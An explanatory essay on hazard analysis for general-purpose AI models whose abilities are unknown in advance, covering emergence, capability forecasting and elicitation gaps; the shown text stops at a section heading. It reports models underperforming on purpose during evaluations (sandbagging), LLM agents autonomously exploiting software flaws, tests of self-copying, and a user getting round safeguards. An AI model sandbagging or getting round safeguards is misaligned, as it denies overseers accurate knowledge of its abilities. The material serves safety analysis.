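# Hazard analysis when a system's capabilities are unknown at design time

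## What hazard analysis needs to know about a system

Hazard analysis means working out, before an accident, how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. Engineers apply it to aircraft, chemical plants, railways and power stations. They normally start from a description of the system's parts, what each part does and where the system will operate. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no complete description of this kind. Their developers train them on very large datasets and then find out by experiment what they can do, and users discover more after release.

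GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 as a general assistant, shows how this can go wrong. Before the release, OpenAI hired outside cybersecurity experts to test whether the model could help an attacker. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the model could explain some flaws in short pieces of source code but "performed poorly at building exploits", the programs that turn a flaw into a break-in. The report concluded that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for exploiting vulnerabilities because it tended to make things up and could take in only a limited amount of text at once.

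Thirteen months later Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, gave GPT-4 a web browser, a terminal, a search engine, a file editor and a code interpreter, connected by 91 lines of code. They tested this agent on 15 publicly known flaws in real software, reproduced in an isolated environment. Given five attempts at each flaw, it exploited 13. Nine other language models and two widely used open-source security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none.

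The two findings conflict less sharply than they seem to. Several of the flaws were of a type the two security tools cannot handle, so the comparison with "existing tools" flatters GPT-4. The agent also had the public description of each flaw in front of it, and without that description its success fell to one in 15. And the model Fang and colleagues used had a stated knowledge cutoff of November 2023, so it must have been a later version than the one OpenAI's experts examined. But an analyst who had read the 2023 judgement as a fixed property of "GPT-4" would have left automated exploitation off the list of dangers, and the list would have been wrong within about a year. (A follow-up study, which *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) summarises, went on to exploit previously unknown flaws with teams of agents.)

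### Loss, hazard and risk

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for safety engineers, define a loss as any outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, damage to property or stolen data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. In their example, whether a release of radioactive material from a nuclear power station kills anyone depends on the wind and on how near the closest town is. The hazard is the release, because the station's engineers can control it but can't control the wind or the town's location. A hazard must also be a state that one could sensibly forbid. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though it can end in a loss, because forbidding it would mean having no aircraft.

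For a language model with access to a terminal, the theft of a company's customer records would be a loss. The corresponding hazard might be that the system runs working exploit code against a machine without its owner's consent. Whether records are then stolen depends on how well the owner has patched the machine, which the developer doesn't control.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of risk in current standards. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains as well as harms. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is the meaning that matters here. Mature industries quantify risk in this sense. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued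 safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead. These are levels of ability at which a model must have extra safeguards, and developers treat them as a stand-in for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that such a threshold captures the possibility of harm but tends to leave out the surroundings, such as who is likely to attack and how. Relying on thresholds also means that a mistake about what the model can do directly affects the decision about how to protect people from it.

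Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, defines risk without using probability, as how well the controls on a system can enforce its safety constraints. A safety constraint is a condition the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard, and analysts usually derive it by negating the hazard. For example, if the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must stay at least that far apart. With this definition, analysts do not have to guess the frequency of events that have never happened, but they still need to know the system's abilities, because they cannot judge how strong a control is without some idea of what it must withstand.

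A finished analysis lists the hazards, the losses each could cause, the constraints, and the scenarios in which those constraints could fail. Engineers use these to derive design changes, test plans and signs of trouble to watch for in operation. The analysis should also record the assumptions that safety depends on, such as "the model cannot write working exploits", because, as Leveson observes, most accidents follow a planned or unplanned change in those assumptions.

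### What the classical methods presuppose

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst lists the components and the known ways each can fail, then traces each failure upward to its effect on the whole system. The analysis depends on that list of failure modes. For the GPT-4 agent, the entry for the language model might include wrong answers, long delays and empty replies. It would not include a working exploit, because a model that produces one on request has not failed in FMEA's sense.

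Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from a known hazard back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Its weakness is that the analyst may not know every cause. Someone drawing a tree for "outsider's server compromised" in 2023 would have included skilled human attackers but, based on OpenAI's evidence, would have had no reason to add a branch in which the model compromises the server alone. No calculation on the other branches would have revealed the omission.

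In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team asks how a plant might depart from each intended function, such as by having more flow than intended, less flow or reverse flow. The method depends on a statement of intent. A pump has one, but the intent behind a general-purpose model is something like "respond usefully to whatever people type", which makes it hard to say what would count as a departure. Ziosi and colleagues describe existing frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on the prompt, attached tools and surrounding software.

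System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method Leveson and Thomas teach, can start from a sketch of who controls what, whereas older techniques require what Leveson calls "a fairly detailed schematic or model of the system". STPA treats accidents as failures to control a process. In its four steps, analysts identify the losses to prevent, diagram the control structure, list unsafe commands, and work out the scenarios that could lead to those commands. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, chooses commands for the controlled process based on its process model, which is its beliefs about that process.

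Leveson and Thomas recount an accident that involved a controller's false belief about the system. During a planned test, a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the aircraft's software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software launched a live missile instead. No component had failed, but the pilot's mental model of the software lacked this function. Unlike FMEA, STPA includes a place for the analyst to record what the controller believes and ask what follows if the belief is false. Somebody still has to think of the missing function, or at least suspect that there is one.

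Traditional hazard analysis concentrated on failure and assumed that a system working as intended was safe, according to McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Engineers had begun to loosen that assumption before language models arrived. Self-driving cars made it untenable, and a newer standard for carmakers covers the safety of the intended function itself. This helps only where the function and its setting are known, and even simple parts are hard to analyse when they are not. One of the three advised on an electric car motor that customers might mount singly on the rear axle, in pairs at the back, or one to each wheel. Analysing the motor independently of its use meant covering every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one actual car. The same analysis of a language model would have to cover far more arrangements.

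Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that when a critical system must fail less than once in a billion demands, testing alone can never provide enough confidence, and engineers need a near-complete understanding of how the system works and what its hazards are. They consider this infeasible for machine learning at present, because training shapes behaviour through examples and leaves the inner workings opaque. They also point out that machines that do new things bring new hazards, as high-pressure steam engines did. Without an adequate description of an AI model, engineers therefore have difficulty listing its hazards as well as estimating how often each will occur.

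### Capability and the things easily mistaken for it

A capability is something a system can do under some feasible way of using, equipping or adapting it, whether or not it usually does so. Feasible ways include adding tools that a competent user might attach and giving the system further training that a determined user might pay for, but exclude anything that requires resources nobody has. What counts as feasible depends on whom the analyst is worried about.

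Propensity is how likely a system is to use a capability in given circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes what models can do from how they tend to behave, and rates current measurements of both as unreliable. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one way to measure propensity. Researchers took anonymised conversations from a recent deployment, cut them off partway and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in ordinary use, and after release they could compare the forecast with the real rate. This method is well suited to estimating everyday misbehaviour, but recent conversations will not include a use that nobody has yet thought of, so a low forecast is weak evidence that the model could not be used that way.

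Typical performance also differs from success over repeated attempts. Fang and colleagues' agent succeeded in 40% of single runs, while the 87% figure counts a flaw as exploited if any of five runs succeeded. The 40% figure suits a customer who wants a job done on the first try, but anyone worried about attackers should use 87%, because attackers can usually try again. Retrying was cheap, since each run cost $3.52 on average.

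Permissions are what the people running a system allow it to reach: the accounts, the tools, the network connection. Without its browser, terminal and other tools, GPT-4 could only have written text in that experiment and could not have attacked anything by itself. It would still have had the capability, which someone else could have used by supplying the tools. Safeguards inside a product also limit the use of a capability without removing it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted an Anthropic model days after its release in June 2026, reportedly because a user had got round safeguards meant to block searches for software flaws. Unlike in the GPT-4 case, the developer had foreseen the ability, but the safeguards failed.

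### Ceilings and floors

People who want to rely on a machine ask how badly it might do. They need a lower bound on its performance: it will get at least this much right, every time. Hazard analysis usually asks how much the machine could do at its best in the wrong hands or the wrong setting, and for that it needs an upper bound. (Where the model itself serves as a safeguard, for instance by screening other software for attacks, the analyst needs the lower bound as well.)

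Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how far apart the two can lie. They gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. For a single question with c correct answers out of n, two formulas summarise the record:

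- pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that at least one of k answers drawn from the n is right;
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that all k of them are right.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a model answers correctly five times out of six, any four of those answers must include a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. But only five of the 15 possible sets of four contain only correct answers, so pass^4 is 33%.

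The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They got at least one of 16 answers right in every family, but all 16 right in only 86% of families on average. The weakest model got at least one right in 98.8% of families and all 16 right in 18.6%. These rates do not carry over to everyday work, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that earlier models sometimes got wrong.

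Much of the shortfall looks like inconsistent use of an ability the model has. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got all four variants right in 80.5% of question families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the variants had been unrelated. But about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and 15 of the 18 models failed one variant of a spatial puzzle whose other three variants caused little difficulty. A model can therefore fail repeatedly on the same wording and still have most of what the task requires.

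The ceiling in this study also applies to only one set-up, in which Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, no preparatory instructions and a single turn to answer. That was a sensible choice for comparing models, but a hazard analyst has to count tools and preparation among the feasible ways of using a system. For that purpose, even pass@4 is a lower bound on capability. One success proves that a system can do something, but a failure can have many causes besides inability. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 failed to exploit two flaws. One had a detailed description in Chinese while the agent's instructions were in English, and the researchers suspected that the mismatch had confused the agent, so translating the description might have been enough.

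Ordinary tests thus raise the known lower bound on a system's capabilities but leave the upper bound unchanged. An inability argument is the claim that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. Anyone making this argument needs either an upper bound from another source or a justification for inferring from failed attempts that nobody could make the system succeed.

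### Four ways a capability can be unknown

Some abilities appear only with more training. In the hacking experiment, GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, ran with the same style of scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in repeated steps. It exploited none of the 15 flaws. An engineer who had only GPT-3.5 to study could not have predicted GPT-4's success from that score. Fang and colleagues suggested that this success might be an emergent capability, an ability that appears in larger or better trained models and is hard to predict from smaller or less trained ones, which lack it. They added that the question needed more investigation. Hazard analysis at design time is difficult because the system to be analysed does not exist yet.

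A finished model can also have abilities that no one has yet brought out. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives a medical example. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher in diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources. GPT-4 working alone beat the conventional group by 16 points, so judging the model by the results of the doctors who used it would have badly underrated it. In a later trial using the same cases, doctor and model each made an independent assessment, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

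Systems can also gain abilities when they are modified later, often by people the original analysts never meet. One of OpenAI's testers connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a chemical synthesis planner and a tool for checking whether a compound was on sale. The combined system found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI noted that the same steps could find substitutes for dangerous compounds. Further training can also add abilities. When an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources, OpenAI cautioned in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that a reliable judgement would need tests on the final version and with training specific to the task. The hacking result is partly an example of later modification and partly one of abilities nobody had brought out, since Fang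 and colleagues used both a newer version of the model and better tools.

Finally, a system may have an ability and not show it under test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes experiments in which models performed worse during evaluations than in other contexts, a pattern researchers call sandbagging. For example, a model might do poorly on a hacking test that it could pass in ordinary use. If an ability only needs the right prompt or tool to appear, failure to find it is better evidence of a real limit when testers are more skilled and have made more attempts. That evidence is much weaker if the model performs differently when it is being tested.

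## Emergent capabilities and whether they can be predicted

Before training starts, a developer knows how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) a new model will have, what data it will learn from and how much computation the training will use. The developer can also test smaller and older models. To do a hazard analysis at this stage, someone would have to predict from this information what the finished model will be able to do. GPT-3.5's score of zero on the 15 software flaws shows that such predictions can fail. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how often they fail and why.

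### Three meanings of "emergent"

Some of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reviews how writers on language models use the word. Some mean that accuracy jumps suddenly as models grow. Others mean that a model can do something, such as legal reasoning, that nobody explicitly trained it to do. Writers in both groups often add that the ability was unpredicted, but neither meaning implies this.

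A capability can be new or appear suddenly and still be predictable. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. A skill that nobody trained for can improve so evenly from one model to the next that the next score is easy to guess. A skill can also grow slowly and still surprise everyone because nobody was testing for it. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a survey running from physics to sociology, treats novelty as the defining feature of emergence. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a single gold atom is not. The survey adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

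For hazard analysis, an ability's predictability matters more directly than whether the developer intended it. Analysts can prepare for a sudden jump if they know roughly when it will come, but not for a gradual gain in a skill they haven't listed. Intent still matters because developers tend to test for the skills they set out to train, so they are more likely to leave other skills unmeasured.

### Abrupt scores and the choice of metric

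Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) started the debate in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, arguing that nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models' scores, because smaller models lack the ability altogether. One of their examples was a task involving three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, taken from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Scores for versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion.

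Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case, an underlying probability of being right can rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score stays flat and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

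A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, each token is correct with probability p, and errors are independent. Exact-match scoring gives credit only for a completely correct answer, so the expected score is p^10.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Expected correct tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right (p^10) |
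|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with independent probability p, raising p from 0.7 to 0.95 increases the average number of correct tokens only from 7 to 9.5, but increases exact-match accuracy, which requires all ten to be correct, from about 3% to about 60%.

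The same reasoning applies to a well-known set of scores for three-digit addition. As Krakauer and colleagues recount, a model with six billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer has four digits and the model gets each digit right independently, those scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of 32%, 53% and 95%. Under these assumptions, per-digit accuracy rose more per doubling of model size between the two smaller models than between the two larger ones, so the jump between the larger models no longer appears.

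Changing the measure also improves the forecast. Extending the two smaller models' exact-match scores in a straight line, per doubling of size, would have predicted under a third for the largest model. Extending the log-odds of per-digit accuracy, ln(p/(1−p)), gives about 85%, close to the actual 80%. But this forecast was made in hindsight from two data points, and it works only because the smaller models sometimes succeeded, since scores of exactly zero could not have been converted.

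Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer. The loss was already improving in small models whose answers were no better than guesses. However, three text-generation tasks still showed a jump under metrics that give partial credit, and many of the abrupt curves came from classification tasks, which don't require long answers. They also could not use the improving loss to predict the scale at which the models' answers would become better than guesses.

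### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

Multiple-choice accuracy is also an all-or-nothing score. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong option 40% gets no credit. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore tested whether jumps on multiple-choice exams would disappear under continuous measures. They took saved intermediate versions of models in training and scored them on two exam collections, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score:

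Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability the model gave to that option. A lower score is better. On a question with four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. A model that puts 40% on the right option and 20% on each of the others scores 0.48. The score therefore changes with small shifts in probability that may leave accuracy unchanged.

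The jumps remained on all three measures, which improved markedly once the model's pretraining loss dropped below a certain level. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log p over unseen text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The finding limits Schaeffer's argument, because the choice of metric can't explain this threshold. It might also help forecasters, because developers can often predict loss. But Du and colleagues could locate the thresholds only because some models had already crossed them.

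Other experiments suggest that two training runs of the same design can produce models with different abilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained to add numbers, varying the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. On sums of unfamiliar length, the models' scores fell into two clusters, even when measured continuously by the loss on each answer's worst token. A forecast of the average score would describe neither cluster. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a related finding that changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion can have as much effect as drawing all the starting weights afresh. It isn't clear how far these results apply to the largest models, which nobody can afford to train hundreds of times for comparison.

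*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Adding layers can therefore make a new ability possible all at once, whichever metric is used, and a designer who knew the task's structure could calculate the minimum in advance. Few of the tasks that worry hazard analysts are understood that well.

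### Why a smooth curve is not enough

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case, and each ability improved smoothly on some measure, a safety analyst could use the curve only by knowing which task to plot and what level of performance is dangerous. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that disputes their conclusion, raises the question of whether an ability that looks abrupt on one metric and gradual on another should still count as emergent, but the analyst needs this information whatever the answer.

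For many harms, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one. An attack with ten necessary steps fails if any step fails, so a steady rise in reliability per step can take the attacker from almost certain failure to probable success. The step reliability at which a model becomes dangerous also depends on circumstances outside the model. With ten steps, a reliability of 0.7 per step gives a 3% chance of success on one attempt and about 13% over five independent attempts. At 0.8, those figures are 11% and 43%. An attacker who can easily retry therefore becomes dangerous at a lower step reliability than one who gets a single chance. Real attackers can also repeat a failed step without starting again, which lowers the threshold further.

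Predicting which tasks will show a sudden jump in scores is harder still. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, according to whether scores rose smoothly, jumped, or stayed flat, and found no clear pattern in the kinds of task where scores jumped. Scores jumped on a relatively small share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks, which surprised them because some of the first known jumps were in arithmetic.

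Experts have also misread flat curves. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model as the remedy. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance, largely because it was bigger. An analyst who had accepted the GPT-3 developers' explanation would have wrongly concluded that models of this type could not do the task.

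A model's size does not reliably show whether it has a capability. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters performed better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in architecture might explain this. A rule such as "models below 100 billion parameters cannot do this" would have failed even if no one had trained a larger model.

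### Forecasts and their errors

Forecasting works best for loss. Researchers train a series of small models, plot loss against training computation and extend the curve. The curve tends to follow a power law, L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computation, and a and b are fitted constants. According to Wei and colleagues, such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale.

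Predicting a particular skill from loss requires another step. OpenAI tried this for GPT-4, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict its pass rate on a set of short programming problems. According to OpenAI's report, the predictions were good for most of the set. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because the method needs smaller models that solve a problem at least some of the time. Those problems are the most relevant to hazard analysis, which is usually concerned with things that no earlier model could do.

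A forecaster without a series of small models to extrapolate from can use other developers' models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines one such method, observational scaling laws. It compresses many models' benchmark scores into a few numbers per model, then fits a curve from those numbers to the score on another task. Kearns found that the main number mostly reflected model size, and that the method overfitted the benchmarks used to fit it because it ignored measurement error. His alternative, which assumes that size influences underlying capabilities and that those capabilities produce noisy scores, predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. Both methods need a benchmark for the task in question and some models' scores on it.

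Forecasts of overall progress don't require choosing a task, but they fail when the trend changes. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports an update that put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. A forecast based on the older figure would have been too low by a factor of three after one year and nearly eleven after two.

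Even loss, the most predictable quantity, has departed from its earlier trend. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The data cover 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits a trend to these data in which loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with OpenAI's first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken more than two and a half years at the old rate, but takes under five months at the new one.

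gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the break occurred because OpenAI fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, people who knew OpenAI's plans might have expected the acceleration, even though outsiders extending the published line would have missed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

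Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out much of what models learn. Loss describes a model after pretraining, before developers apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and behaving as intended. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on this later stage. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The company built its first reasoning models in that period, and an analyst tracking only loss would have seen little progress.

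Better data and training methods also change how much ability a given amount of computation produces. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed amount of computation, newer data brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact ratio may not carry over. But a developer who fits a curve to last year's small models and then trains on better data can't rely on that curve to predict the new model's abilities.

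Trends also differ between developers and between tests. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's general capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration on four measures of progress and found no sign of it on one, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on work under such limits. An analyst following only that test would have seen steady progress and missed the acceleration.

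### The origin of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is a clear recent example of a model with a dangerous skill that its developer did not set out to teach. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic's own account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their software before such models became widely available.

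"Not trained for" here means only that the training did not target hacking directly. Finding and repairing a fault in code takes much of the knowledge needed to exploit it, and training a model to work on code without supervision also develops the persistence that an attack requires. Anthropic's training could therefore improve the model's hacking ability without including any hacking exercises.

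The evidence for a jump is fairly good. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's exploit development "a step-change over previous frontier models". As Anthropic researchers, Cheng and colleagues had access that outsiders lacked and an interest in the result, but outside evaluators reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI checked the model against about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in exploit development. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. Cheng and colleagues were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. This is the kind of task where, by the p^10 arithmetic, modest gains in each step should produce a sharp rise in overall success, though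 nobody has shown that this explains the jump.

Anyone who had seen AISI's record of models' hacking ability, or Fang and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4, had good reason to list exploit development as a hazard. AISI had tracked this ability since 2023, and two years before its tests of Mythos Preview the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. But it was uncertain how good the next model would be. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz describes a combined index of benchmarks on which Anthropic's models had followed a clear trend until Mythos Preview scored above it. He considers this unsurprising because the model was larger than its predecessors. That is a reasonable explanation in hindsight, but a useful forecast would have needed a numerical estimate of how much the extra size would add.

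### What an analyst can assume before training

When earlier models occasionally succeed at a task, it is prudent to assume that the next one will succeed often and be able to combine such successes to complete longer tasks. This assumption does little harm if it is wrong, and an analyst who made it would have identified the main danger in Mythos Preview. The analyst should base it on the general skills the developer intends to improve as well as on tests of harmful tasks. If the developer plans a model that writes and debugs software unsupervised, the hazard list should include finding and exploiting software flaws, even if the training data contain no security exercises.

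A numerical forecast is worth making for a named task if several smaller models already have some success on it and the data and training methods stay much the same. Given how far METR's estimates moved, the forecast should be a wide range, and the analysis should record the conditions the forecast depends on. For instance, if the developer later adds a long stage of reinforcement learning, a forecast based on pretraining loss no longer applies to the model that people will use.

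Failure by every smaller model supports much weaker conclusions. It may justify assigning a low probability to the next model's success if scores are also flat on a continuous measure, since that rules out the kind of hidden progress Wei and colleagues found. Even then, the thresholds Du and colleagues reported mean that the ability could still appear suddenly. A claim that the new model will be unable to do a task therefore needs other support, such as a proof that the architecture has too few layers. Such proofs exist only for a few artificial tasks.

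No published method identifies which tasks to forecast. Forecasters extend performance curves only for abilities that someone has thought to measure, so an analyst has to assume that the finished model will have some abilities nobody forecast. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by testing saved versions during training, as Du and colleagues did, which replaces one long forecast with several short ones. Those tests also cover only the tasks someone chose, and better prompts or tools can still raise a model's performance after training.

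## Latent capabilities and the gap between tested and attainable performance

Once training is over, a developer can test the model itself instead of extrapolating from smaller ones. The scores still show only how the model performs with the testers' prompts, tools and budget. A latent capability is one that an existing model already has, or that somebody can give it with little effort, but that nobody has yet brought out. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's tested performance and the best performance anyone could have obtained from it.

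Nobody can measure this gap directly, because nobody knows the best attainable performance. Researchers can compare an early result with a later, better one, which gives a minimum size for the gap. They can also train a model to hide a known ability and see how much of that ability testers recover.

### A common unit for later improvements

A post-training enhancement is a technique that developers or users apply after the main training run to improve performance at low cost. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, analysed fourteen of them using published results. The enhancements had been tested on different benchmarks, and a ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a general knowledge quiz. So they asked how much more training computation would have produced the same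 improvement.

Suppose a model trained with computation C scores p, and the same model with the enhancement scores p*. Let C′ be the computation needed to train an unenhanced model that scores p*. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised the score as much as training with five times the computation would have.

For example, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset.) Toolformer beat the far larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. Most of the survey's figures are minimums like this, because published results seldom include an unenhanced model with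 exactly the same score.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of each answer, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
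| An agent that searches over possible solutions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so fine-tuning a model of that size would typically cost less than $500,000 and sometimes less than $5,000. A great many organisations that could not afford the original training run could therefore afford the enhancement.

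A gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't make a model equivalent to one trained with 20 times the computation, because extra training computation tends to help with almost everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic but does little for translation. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had limited confidence in any single estimate. Their figures also date from 2023, and developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into models before release, so adding those gains to a current model's score would count some improvements twice. The survey remains useful for hazard analysis as evidence that cheap changes made after training can matter as much as a much larger training run.

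### Routes to a higher score

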